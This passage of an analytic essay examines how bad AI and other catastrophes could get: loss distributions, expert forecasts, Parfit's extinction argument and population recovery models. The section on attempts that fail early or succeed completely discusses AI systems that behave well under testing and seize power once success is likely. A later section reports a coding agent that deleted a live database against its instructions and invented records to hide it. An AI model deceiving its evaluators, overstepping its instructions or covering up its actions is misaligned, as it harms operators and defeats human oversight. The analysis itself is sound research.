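The tail of financial losses could also be thinner than the tail of victims. During the NotPetya attack, companies that had heard about it shut down their computers before the malware reached them. In data breaches, the loss per stolen record tends to fall as the breach gets larger. The cost of even a well-known incident is uncertain. For the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update hit many organisations, Henderson and colleagues use a figure of $1.7 billion, while Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens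 of billions of dollars for the United States alone.

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) gives an exponent of about 1.33 for losses from attacks on decentralised finance (financial services that run on blockchains). If this is a density exponent, a is 0.33 and the largest attacks account for most of the expected losses. If it is a tail exponent, smaller attacks do. The paper also presents a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation of the power law, but in the usual test a value that low would count against it. Fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the losses, but that concentration alone doesn't establish a power law.

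Shared software is another reason to expect very large losses. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of businesses at once. Suppose that 900 businesses each have a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. If the failures are independent, an average of nine businesses will have one each year, and the chance that more than 30 will in any given year is below 1 in 100 million. Now suppose that every failure comes from a defect in one of three models, with 300 businesses relying on each. The average is still nine a year, but in about 3% of years at least 300 businesses have a failure at once.

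This example has a much heavier tail than the first, but no year has between 1 and 299 failures. Correlation is therefore good evidence that some AI losses will be extreme, but it doesn't suggest that their sizes will form a continuous range.

A large loss could also set off others. Trout and colleagues describe a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage that eventually costs the United States several trillion dollars of output, because insurers withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI and investors leave. They compare it with the period after 11 September 2001, when the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded airlines. Their lead author works for an AI insurance company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But the mechanism resembles the escalation of wars, in which early losses multiply later ones.

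### Attempts that fail early or succeed completely

An AI system that tried to take power from people might produce a very different distribution, with one peak for small failures and another for total successes. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems that understand their situation and have goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. Such a system would have a reason to behave well during testing, because people are more likely to give power to a system that seems useful and safe. It might seek power openly only once its chances of success were good.

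If so, the systems that acted early would mostly be weak ones that misjudged their chances, and people would stop them before they did much harm. The systems that waited would be hard to stop by the time they acted, so few attempts would cause an intermediate amount of harm.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the premises of Carlsmith's argument, two of which concern scale. One is that AI systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. The next is that some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers all of humanity. By making this a separate premise, Carlsmith leaves room for a disaster that does trillions of dollars of damage but stops short of disempowering humanity.

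Some models don't include partial disasters. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), an AI system gains a decisive advantage over humanity if it rapidly becomes superintelligent and nobody contains it. Containment either works or fails in this model, so it assumes two humps in the distribution of harm and can't be evidence for them.

The two humps could arise if an attempted takeover became more likely to escalate as it grew. Suppose that an attempt has killed 8 people. Reaching 8 billion deaths would take nine tenfold steps. If the attempt has a 30% chance of completing each step, the death tolls follow a power law much like that of wars, and about one attempt in 50,000 kills everyone. Now suppose that the chance is 30% for the first three steps but 90% for each later one, because by then the system has acquired money, computers and weapons. About 97%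 of attempts still end below 8,000 deaths. Of the rest, 53% kill everyone, and the other 47% are spread thinly over the six tenfold bands between 8,000 and 8 billion deaths.

The dispute is therefore about whether an AI system becomes harder or easier to stop as the damage grows. It might become harder to stop because it could copy itself and use what it had seized to seize more. But thousands of deaths would turn governments and companies against it, as frightened people change their behaviour in an epidemic, and this might make it easier to stop. There is little evidence either way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that known ways for AI systems to fail do not by themselves establish a probability of extinction, and that severe disruption and failed oversight do not explain how a loss would become permanent.

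The second hump might also not appear in a count of deaths. Carlsmith's argument ends with humanity losing power, which need not mean that everyone dies. A peaceful takeover would add no deaths to the count, even if humanity lost all control. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes extinction from near-extinction and from a loss of autonomy, in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices. Freitas-Groff compared advanced AI with earlier inventions, dominant species and large organisations. On average, the comparisons implied that AI would control 16% to 26% of humanity's present resources, but that the chance of extinction by 2070 was only 0.03% to 4%.

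### Dragon kings and thresholds

The physicist Didier Sornette uses the term "dragon king" for an event that is far larger than the rest of its distribution would lead us to expect, because a separate mechanism produced it. In an ordinary heavy tail, the largest events have the same causes as the small ones but grew for longer. If AI accidents and misuse followed a power law and an AI takeover resulted from a separate mechanism, the takeover would be a dragon king.

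As with wars, the largest events in a heavy tail can lie far apart without any separate mechanism. Under a power law with exponent a, the chance that the largest event is at least r times as large as the second largest is r^(−a). With the exponent for wars, the largest event would be at least 100 times as large as the second largest in about 9% of records. With the exponent for terrorism, this would happen in only about 0.16% of records. A dragon king is therefore hardest to recognise in the hazards with the heaviest tails. After extinction, no one would be left to make this comparison, so evidence for a separate mechanism has to come from studying AI systems directly.

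Perrier describes a break at the bottom of the distribution instead of the top. In his model, α varies randomly and might represent the computing power behind a system or the strength of an attack on its safeguards. The loss is zero when α is below a critical value α_c. Above that value, the system jumps to a new state x, and the loss is Y = |x|^p, where p sets how quickly loss grows with x. The distribution therefore has a point mass at zero loss and a continuous tail above it.

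The tail's weight depends on how x behaves beyond the threshold, and the paper allows for two possibilities. In one, the jump is largest just past the threshold, with x proportional to (α − α_c)^(−m) for some positive m. A loss greater than y then occurs only if α lands in a narrow strip above α_c, whose width is proportional to y^(−1/(mp)). If α is about equally likely to land anywhere near the threshold, then

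P(Y > y) ∝ y^(−1/(mp))

This is a power law with exponent a = 1/(mp), even if α itself has a thin tail. With m = 1/2 and p = 2, the exponent is 1.

In the other case, x grows as α moves further past the threshold, in proportion to (α − α_c)^m. A loss greater than y then requires α to exceed α_c by an amount proportional to y^(1/(mp)), so losses have a heavy tail only if large values of α are common enough. If α follows an exponential, then with the same m and p the losses do too. (Perrier's theorem runs the two cases together, which would mean that the chance of an enormous loss never falls below the chance of crossing the threshold.)

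Perrier calls this a toy model, and he doesn't fit it to data. But it shows that a sudden change in an AI system's behaviour need not produce two humps in the distribution of losses. The system either crosses the threshold or doesn't, but the losses after a crossing can vary continuously over many orders of magnitude.

### What might fill the middle

Critics of the two-humped distribution can reply that partial failures and contained attempts would fill the gap between the humps. Many companies and governments will build AI systems, with different abilities, goals and safeguards. Carlsmith expects that if advanced systems deceive people, less advanced ones will do so first and more clumsily. Some systems would act too soon, and some would do serious damage before people shut them down. Even if each type of system had its own sharp threshold, combining many types with different thresholds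 would make the gap less distinct.

AI has already caused harm on a small scale. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent made by the company Replit that had instructions to change nothing. It deleted a live database and invented about 4,000 records to cover this up. Failures like this are at the low end of the severity range, but there are no known cases in the middle, where a system acting against its operators' wishes would have killed thousands of people.

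Those cases might stay rare because, as Carlsmith argues, systems should make fewer mistakes that lead people to correct them as they get better at foreseeing the consequences of their actions. He adds that people may also get better at detecting bad behaviour. Cases of intermediate severity would become common only if people remained able to catch strong systems, but caught them too late to prevent serious harm.

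A medium-sized AI disaster could also change the chance of a larger one. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people could use AI accidents as an opportunity to ban more powerful systems, though they doubt that every country would agree while each has so much to gain from continuing. If a ban followed and held, a larger disaster would become less likely. The severity of later disasters would then depend on earlier ones, whereas Clauset's model of war treats severities as independent draws from a fixed distribution.

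The reply is most convincing for misuse and accidents, which vary in size for many ordinary reasons. It is weaker for systems that can choose when to act. Since AI could cause harm in all these ways, the overall distribution of severity might be continuous across the range where most disasters fall and still have a cluster of outcomes at the most severe end.

### Harm without separate events

Severity distributions describe separate events, but some AI risks may not come as events at all. Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls such risks accumulative, because many smaller harms build up until society can no longer cope. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) develops a related account. In this account, AI causes several kinds of harm, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, which interact and do much more damage together than they would separately. The combined damage then causes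 an existential catastrophe or amounts to one.

No single agent or sudden event is responsible for the gradual forms of this harm. Bales assumes a world in which no one actor dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI system has limitless ambitions, so the account doesn't depend on a takeover attempt. Carlsmith makes a similar point about his own subject, that many uncoordinated AI systems could together cause a catastrophe even if no single system was responsible.

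Anyone plotting such harms must first decide what counts as one event. Bales points out that someone could count Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's as separate events, though this would be neither natural nor useful. The choice affects the tail of the distribution, because 100 connected failures that each kill 10,000 people could be recorded as 100 events of magnitude 4 or one event of magnitude 6. Historians face the same problem when deciding whether several linked conflicts were one war, but declarations, battles and treaties usually help them decide.

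One solution is to measure harm per year instead of per event, as Vasco Grilo did for deaths in conflicts. That would work for deaths with a clear cause, but less well for a slow loss of trust or political power, or for deaths that follow from unemployment, since someone would have to estimate how many would have occurred without AI. Yearly figures might also rise steadily instead of varying at random, and then the past distribution would be of little use for predicting the next year. On this account, premise (2) is inapplicable rather than false.

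### What experts expect

Because the data are poor, researchers have turned to expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. MIT FutureTech lists the definitions, two of which appear below.

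| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Less than $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

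The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations carried on as usual. The highest figure in the study's list of the most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical and affordable precautions, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

If the 18 risks were independent, the experts' answers would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. The implied chance is lower because the risks overlap. For example, an AI-designed biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon.

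The figures are also hard to reconcile with a tail like that of wars. Suppose deaths in fatal AI incidents followed a power law that started at one death, with an exponent of 0.53. About one incident in 1,500 would kill more than a million people, so a 10% chance of such a disaster within five years would require about 160 fatal incidents from a single risk, or about 26 million with the exponent for terrorism. The experts may expect AI to have an even heavier tail or to become much more dangerous very quickly. They may also have been considering other harms, since a loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies.

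The answers don't settle whether the distribution has two humps. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts put substantial probability on the middle levels as well as the top one, which seems to count against a gap. But the published figures are averages across experts. If some expected small harms, others medium ones and others disaster, the average would look smooth even if each expert's forecast had a gap. The top level also covers everything from a million deaths to extinction, so the figures can't show a gap within that range.

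Forecasts of extinction give more information about the top of the curve. Saeri and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasters estimated a chance of roughly 3% that AI will cause human extinction this century. Under a power law with the exponent for wars and a hard cut-off, about 30% of the disasters that killed at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone. A 3% chance of extinction would then imply about a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale, which is at least coherent. Under the soft cut-off, only about one such disaster in 49,000 would leave fewer than 100 survivors. A 3% chance of extinction would then require about 1,500 disasters this century that each killed at least a tenth of humanity.

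Forecasters who stand by the 3% must therefore expect either an abrupt end to the curve or a separate route to extinction, such as a takeover. But they may not have thought about the curve when they chose that figure. Freitas-Groff notes that most people struggle to judge probabilities close to zero and may settle on a figure like 1% for anything they consider unlikely. If the true chance of extinction were one in a million, a forecaster who did this would greatly overstate it, and readers could wrongly infer that the forecaster expected a break in the distribution.

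## Whether extinction is a jump in how bad a catastrophe is

We could know the exact chance that AI or war would kill everyone without knowing how much worse that would be than killing almost everyone. According to premise (3), badness rises with the death toll and never jumps. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known argument against this.

### Parfit's comparison

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes, which are peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expects most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

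Parfit's answer depends on the future that the second war would prevent. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, which would be less than a second if its whole possible history lasted a day. Counting deaths alone gives the opposite answer. With 8 billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more, so the first difference is 99 times the second.

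Parfit thinks two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. Others care little about the sum of happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would regret the loss of the highest achievements, which are still to come.

Both groups must assume that future lives or achievements count, that there would be many of them and they would be good, and that humanity would recover from the war that kills 99% of people. Parfit leaves the last assumption largely unstated.

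If each life counts equally, his ranking of the second difference above the first holds as long as extinction prevents more than 7.84 billion future lives, which is about 60 years of births at the current rate. For the second difference to be "very much greater", the future has to be much larger. Bostrom's conservative estimate is 10^16 future lives, which would make the second difference more than a million times the first.

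### Views on which the jump shrinks or vanishes

Anyone who holds a person-affecting view rejects the first premise, because on that view an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in 2017 that extinction would wrong the people who suffered or died early because of it, but not the people who would never exist. If this view is right, the war that kills everyone is only about 1% worse than the war that kills 99%, and premise (3) stands.

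This view fits the common judgement that a couple who decide not to have a happy child harm nobody. Parfit's main objection is that our choices affect which people will exist. Suppose a government chooses a cheap energy policy that will kill many people in a few centuries. Under a safer policy, different couples would have met and different people would have existed. If the victims' lives are still worth living, the cheap policy is worse for no one, so it isn't wrong on a narrow person-affecting view. Parfit considers this conclusion clearly false. On his "No-Difference View", the deaths are just as bad as they would be if the policy were worse for the victims.

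This is a strong objection to narrow person-affecting views. But it concerns how well things go for whoever exists in the future, and doesn't directly show that having no future people would be a loss. Parfit also admitted that he had not found a theory that handles such cases without implying other conclusions he could not accept.

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?*, strongly disagrees with Parfit's case for a more impersonal morality. He would base concern for the distant future on people's shared commitment to humanity as a vast project. Extinction would end that project, so someone who rejects Parfit's ethics could still see extinction as a special loss and a jump in how bad a catastrophe is.

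A few philosophers doubt that extinction is the worst of Parfit's three outcomes. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, name David Benatar and Richard Pettigrew. Benatar holds that coming into existence is always a harm, so the absence of future people is no loss. Pettigrew argues that because the future might contain enormous suffering as well as enormous happiness, someone sufficiently averse to risk could prefer that there be no future.

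Discounting the future also removes most of the jump. If the importance of a life falls by 5% for each year of delay, all future years together count for only about 20 years at today's value. Suppose everyone now alive has 40 years left. Their own lost years would then make up about 86% of the loss from extinction, and all later generations would add only the remaining 14%. Parfit rejects such discounting. He points out that, at this rate, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (The exact figure is closer to 300 million, which hardly weakens his point.)

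The second premise, that the future would be long and good, is partly empirical. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common estimates of the value at stake ignore the risks humanity will still face after surviving the present ones. If the chance of extinction is 10% in every century, humanity can expect to last about ten more centuries, with roughly 130 billion births at the current rate. Parfit's second difference is still greater than the first, but by a factor of about 16 instead of a million. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) concludes that a high estimate of existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, because surviving one danger gains less if later ones are likely to destroy humanity anyway.

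*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* suggests that preventing extinction soon may mostly lead to worlds only slightly better than those where it happens. Parfit's comparison should therefore use the average value of the futures that would follow survival, not the value of the best ones.

Even if extinction were not a jump in how bad a catastrophe is, there would still be good reason to prevent catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing them does not depend on giving great weight to the distant future.

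### What people judge when asked

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged whether the difference between no catastrophe and 80% was greater than the difference between 80% and 100%. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible.

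The main study randomly divided 1,251 British participants among five versions of the question. The first was the basic version. The second replaced the human victims with zebras, and the third had the catastrophe make people sterile instead of killing them. The fourth reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. The fifth described an extremely long and happy future that humanity would enjoy unless everyone died. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans, and two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. The table shows how many judged the second difference to be greater.

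| Version | British participants | American participants | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about what most people think, even though the first difference in this version involves only four times as many deaths as the second, compared with 99 times in his.

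Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. The results from the reminder version support this, and so do those from the zebra version, if people feel less strongly about individual zebras than about individual people. The sterility version is weaker evidence because its difference from the basic version was not statistically significant in the American sample.

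The last version stipulates two of Parfit's premises, a wonderful future and a full recovery. Most people who accepted those stipulations reached his conclusion, so they seem to accept the remaining premise, that future lives or achievements count. About a quarter of the British participants did not reach his conclusion, as we would expect of people with a person-affecting view. In a separate group of 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% of those who answered the basic version judged the second difference to be greater.

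Newer surveys give a reason not to rely much on such answers. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 66–70% of their American and Chinese samples thought extinction within a century would be bad. Most of the rest thought it would be neither good nor bad. When Americans ranked eight problems by importance, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

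In one of the experiments, participants stated how likely extinction would have to be this century to become society's highest priority. Some of them had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others. Extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people as the destruction of the city, so someone who counted only deaths should need at most a 0.0125% chance of extinction, even if they would give the city top priority only if its destruction were certain. Most participants therefore did not set priorities in proportion to the number of deaths, and their answers are weak evidence of how badness should rise with severity.

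### Replacing the jump with a chance

The third premise, recovery, places the jump exactly at the death of the last person. Before a catastrophe, nobody can know whether the survivors would recover. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* therefore suggests asking how an event changes the probability of a lasting future, rather than whether it destroys that future.

In a simple version of this idea, the expected loss from a catastrophe with N deaths is

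L(N) = N · v + q(N) · V

Here v is the loss from each death, V is the value of humanity's future, and q(N) is the chance that N deaths end that future. Parfit in effect assumes that q is 0 for every catastrophe with survivors and 1 for extinction, so the whole loss of V comes with the last death. If smaller catastrophes might also end humanity's future, some of that loss comes at lower death tolls.

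Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* is the most detailed attempt to estimate part of q. She considers three catastrophes that cause civilisation to collapse and asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

- **50% dead, with buildings and climate intact.** Extinction is "exceedingly unlikely". After a violent struggle over supplies, tens of millions of people or more could live by farming, hunting and gathering.
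- **90% dead, with a nuclear winter.** Extinction is "very unlikely". Farming might remain possible in places such as Australia and New Zealand, and the cold would last a decade at most.
- **99.99% dead, with a severe winter and a biological attack.** Extinction is "fairly unlikely", although 800,000 scattered survivors would have to find one another and withstand droughts and disease.

Her best guess is that the chance of extinction passes 50% once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate. A genetically viable population needs far fewer people, perhaps 100 to 1,000.

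Rodriguez's main argument is that extinction would require many separate groups to all die out. If 800,000 survivors lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out independently, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000, it is 45%. These results depend heavily on the groups being independent. A long winter or a persistent disease would affect many groups at once, and Rodriguez acknowledges that such correlation would raise the risk. She describes her work as a first step and spent only a few hours on several of the questions.

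### The curve with numbers

Rodriguez gives most of her estimates in words, so any formula for q is only an illustration. One that roughly agrees with her, for catastrophes that kill at least half of humanity and leave s survivors, is

q = 1 / (1 + √(s / 25,000))

This gives a 36% chance of losing the future if 80,000 people survive and a 64% chance if 8,000 do. The next table counts each death as the loss of one life (v = 1) and compares three values of V: zero, as on a person-affecting view; 130 billion lives, from the example with a 10% risk of extinction per century; and Bostrom's 10^16.

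| Share killed | Survivors | q | Expected loss, V = 0 | Expected loss, V = 130 billion | Expected loss, V = 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | 0.25% | 4 billion | 4.3 billion | 25 trillion |
| 99% | 80 million | 1.7% | 7.9 billion | 10.2 billion | 174 trillion |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 15% | 8 billion | 27.5 billion | 1,500 trillion |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | 64% | 8 billion | 91 billion | 6,400 trillion |
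| 100% | 0 | 100% | 8 billion | 138 billion | 10,000 trillion |

For example, if 99% of people die and V is 130 billion, the expected loss is 7.92 billion lives plus 1.7% of 130 billion, or about 10.2 billion in all.

There is no jump at the last death. One person cannot repopulate the Earth, so q has already reached 1 when only one survivor remains (the formula gives a slightly low value for the last few survivors), and the last death adds only one more life to the loss. In this literal sense, premise (3) is true even for someone who values the future enormously.

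But the curve is extremely steep near its end. With V at 10^16, about 98% of the possible loss comes from the last 1% of deaths. Between 99% and 100%, each further death adds an average of about 120 million lives to the expected loss, compared with about 38,000 between 50% and 99%. This part of the curve looks vertical when plotted against deaths on an ordinary scale, but it slopes gently when plotted against the number of survivors on a logarithmic scale, with q rising from 5% to 85% as survivors fall from 8 million to 800. Someone can therefore deny that extinction is a jump and still think that catastrophes close to extinction deserve far more attention than smaller ones.

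Parfit's ranking also holds, even if recovery isn't certain. When V is very large, the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war as long as recovery is more likely than not after 99% of people die (q is below 50%).

A defender of the jump might correctly reply that the smoothness comes from our ignorance, since in any particular history humanity either recovers or doesn't, and the loss of V is sudden. But that loss doesn't happen at a fixed death toll. It could become inevitable with 5,000 survivors in one history and 5 million in another, and people deciding what to prevent can't know in advance which history they are in. The future could also be lost without mass death, which would make q positive even when N is zero.

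The share of the risk to humanity's future that comes from outright extinction depends on the severity distribution as well as on q. Suppose that wars follow Clauset's power law with Hanson's soft cut-off, under which people differ greatly in their ability to survive. With this formula for q, the chance of a war that kills at least half of humanity and ends its future is then about 1 in 560,000 per year. About 60% of this risk comes from wars with at least 8 million survivors, and less than 1% from wars with fewer than 100. With the hard cut-off, more than 99% of the risk comes from wars that kill everyone. So someone who cares only about the long-term future might have good reason to concentrate on catastrophes with many survivors, but only if the cut-off is soft.

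### Surviving without recovering

Rodriguez's estimates cover only part of q. In an interview with her, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours distinguishes two ways a catastrophe could permanently limit what humanity achieves. The survivors might die out within decades, which is the only one of the two she estimates, or they might persist for hundreds or thousands of years without recovering.

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* models the longer history as a series of moves between states, such as collapse, recovery, extinction and settlement of other star systems, with a fixed probability for each move. Suppose each collapse has a 30% chance of leading to a secure future, a 10% chance of leading to extinction and a 60% chance of leading to recovery and then another collapse. The cycle repeats until civilisation is either secure or extinct, so the eventual chance of extinction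 is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. Counting only the first collapse would give 10%.

The chances of recovery might also worsen with each collapse. *Population After a Catastrophe* warns that a preindustrial society might be unable to rebuild advanced civilisation with an altered climate and depleted fossil fuels, and considers eventual extinction likely in that case. One reader doubted that the whole world would become preindustrial even if 90% of people died, because some regions might keep their industry.

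### Whether the population would return

Humanity could also rebuild its technology but remain permanently smaller. The formula for L leaves this out, because it treats V as either wholly lost or wholly kept. If f(N) is the share of the future that N deaths would cost even when humanity survives, the expected loss becomes

L(N) = N · v + [q(N) + (1 − q(N)) · f(N)] · V

Alexandrie and Eden examine this third possibility. They accept that future lives count equally and that the future is probably vast, and ask whether standard economic models predict that the population would return to its earlier course. Each model makes a different assumption about how people decide to have children.

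In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. If half of humanity dies, each survivor has more land and a higher income, so people have more children until the population reaches its old limit.

In the social norms model, people aim for a family size their culture considers desirable. A catastrophe doesn't change that aim, so a population that has fallen by half stays at half of what it would otherwise have been.

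In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic model of modern fertility, a shortage of workers has two opposing effects. Wages rise, so people can afford more children. But parents also lose more income for the time they spend raising each child, which gives them a reason to have fewer. With the parameter values that Alexandrie and Eden chose, the population partly recovers if less than 13% of people die. If more die, the second effect is stronger, and the long-run fall in population is proportionally larger than the initial one.

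The result also depends on what else the catastrophe destroys. A pandemic kills people but leaves factories standing, so the survivors have more capital each. A nuclear war might destroy half the people and half the capital, which Alexandrie calls an "all-factor shock". Wages and wealth per person would then stay about the same, so the survivors would have no economic reason to change the number of children they have. The table shows the long-run population after half of humanity dies.

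| Model | Only people die | People, capital and natural resources all fall by half |
|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Full recovery | Stays at half |
| Social norms | Stays at half | Stays at half |
| Barro-Becker | Falls below half | Stays at half |

If the population never recovers, f(N) equals the share of people killed. With V at 10^16, a catastrophe that killed half of humanity would then eliminate about 5,000 trillion lives, instead of the 25 trillion in the earlier table. The war that kills 99% of people would eliminate 99% of future lives, so the first of Parfit's differences would again be 99 times the second. Both the jump and the steep rise would disappear, even for a utilitarian who counts every future life.

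### What follows for spending

To compare ways of spending money, Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments care only about people now alive. A government reduces each risk until the last dollar spent on every one does the same good by that standard:

C′ᵢ · (Uᵢ − U₀) = λ

C′ᵢ is the change in the probability of event i per extra dollar, U₀ and Uᵢ are the numbers of present lives without and with the event, and λ is the same for every event. A donor who also cares about future generations gains C′ᵢ · (Wᵢ − W₀) per dollar, where W counts all present and future lives. Substituting from the first equation turns this into λ times

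(Wᵢ − W₀) / (Uᵢ − U₀)

They measure U and W as shares of their normal values and define the long-term value ratio as the percentage of all lives that are lost divided by the percentage of present lives that are lost. The ratio is 1 (100/100) for extinction. For a catastrophe that kills 10% of people, it is close to 0 if the population soon recovers, exactly 1 if the population stays 10% smaller, and more than 1 if the shortfall grows. Preventing extinction is therefore the best use of the donor's money only if populations recover from smaller catastrophes.

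Alexandrie and Eden illustrate this with an unusual programme that spends $5,000 on malaria nets to save a life and adds $40,000 of capital, so that the extra person doesn't reduce capital per head. If the Barro-Becker model held for ever and humanity could expect 10^24 future lives, $100 spent this way would add about 275 billion lives, compared with an earlier estimate of 200 million for biosecurity spending. They warn against taking the 275 billion figure literally, and claim only that interventions as cost-effective as preventing extinction may exist.

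The ratio is also limited as a guide to spending because it assumes that governments have gone equally far in using up the cheapest ways to reduce each risk. If they have neglected extinction risks in particular, the next dollar spent on them would achieve more than the ratio implies.

*Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a forum post on the published version of the paper, objects that spending on prevention shifts the whole severity distribution, not just the likelihood of one severity. Better disease surveillance makes small epidemics, huge ones and extinction less likely, whichever of these it was meant to prevent. The post concludes that this narrows the differences between ways of spending but doesn't show which is best.

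### Economic models over a very long future

The models describe how families respond to wages, wealth and custom, and applying them to thousands or millions of years is a large extrapolation. The calibrated Barro-Becker model has no technological progress, and Alexandrie and Eden note that cloning or copying minds into computers might change reproduction completely.

The main objection to the claim that a catastrophe could make the population permanently smaller is that population growth would resume through evolution. If some groups have more children and pass on the values or traits responsible, they will come to make up most of humanity. A group of a million people that grew by 1% a year would number 8 billion after about 900 years. Natural resources would eventually limit growth again, as in the Malthusian model, and the effect of the original catastrophe would disappear. Alexandrie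 and Eden accept that this could happen, and add that AI might have a similar effect if machine labour multiplied until it ran short of energy or land.

But children don't always keep their parents' family size or way of life, and the paper cites research finding that heritability isn't enough to guarantee continued growth. Many countries are richer than ever, yet their birth rates are now too low to replace their populations. *Population After a Catastrophe* argues that the values behind low birth rates would largely survive a disaster, and that the population would settle far below its present level if industry returned quickly. A smaller population would also have less time to find a way out of a permanent decline.

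Whether a slow recovery matters depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If that were a billion years, 10,000 years with a reduced population would reduce the total number of future lives by at most about 0.001%, so the speed of recovery would hardly matter as long as it happened. If it were only 1,000 years, a recovery that took 900 years would come too late to replace most of the lost lives. The case for treating extinction as far worse than a catastrophe with survivors is therefore strongest if humanity has a very long future and its population eventually returns to a natural limit.

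## Existential catastrophe as a matter of degree

Extinction is a fairly sharp event, because either someone is alive or nobody is. Greaves shows that defining existential catastrophe as extinction still requires two refinements. Humanity will die out eventually, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. And if humans evolved into another species that lived equally well, *Homo sapiens* would disappear without necessarily losing anything of value. Her refined definition is therefore the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

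Existential catastrophe also covers disasters that humanity survives, and these can destroy any share of its future. A definition that includes them has to specify how much loss counts as existential.

### Three definitions

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* expands the grid of scope and intensity that Bostrom drew in 2002. Scope now has five levels: personal, local, global, trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Intensity, which Bostrom renames "severity", measures how badly each person fares rather than how many die. Its three levels are imperceptible, endurable and crushing. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and crushing, and a short-lived global tyranny is global and crushing.

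Existential risks are those in the grid whose harm is both pan-generational and crushing. "Crushing" means either death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life, so someone has to decide how large a fall is drastic. Bostrom's definition also uses the word "drastic". It covers premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. He also includes futures in which humanity develops advanced technology but uses it "dismally", meaning that it achieves only a small part of the possible value.

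Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". According to Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord includes cases where the destruction is nearly complete and leaves "the thresholds vague". He describes these as cases where "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". If humanity lost 60% of its potential, the greater part would be gone, but more than "very little" would remain. Convergence Analysis would require the loss of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, and would put smaller lasting losses in a separate category.

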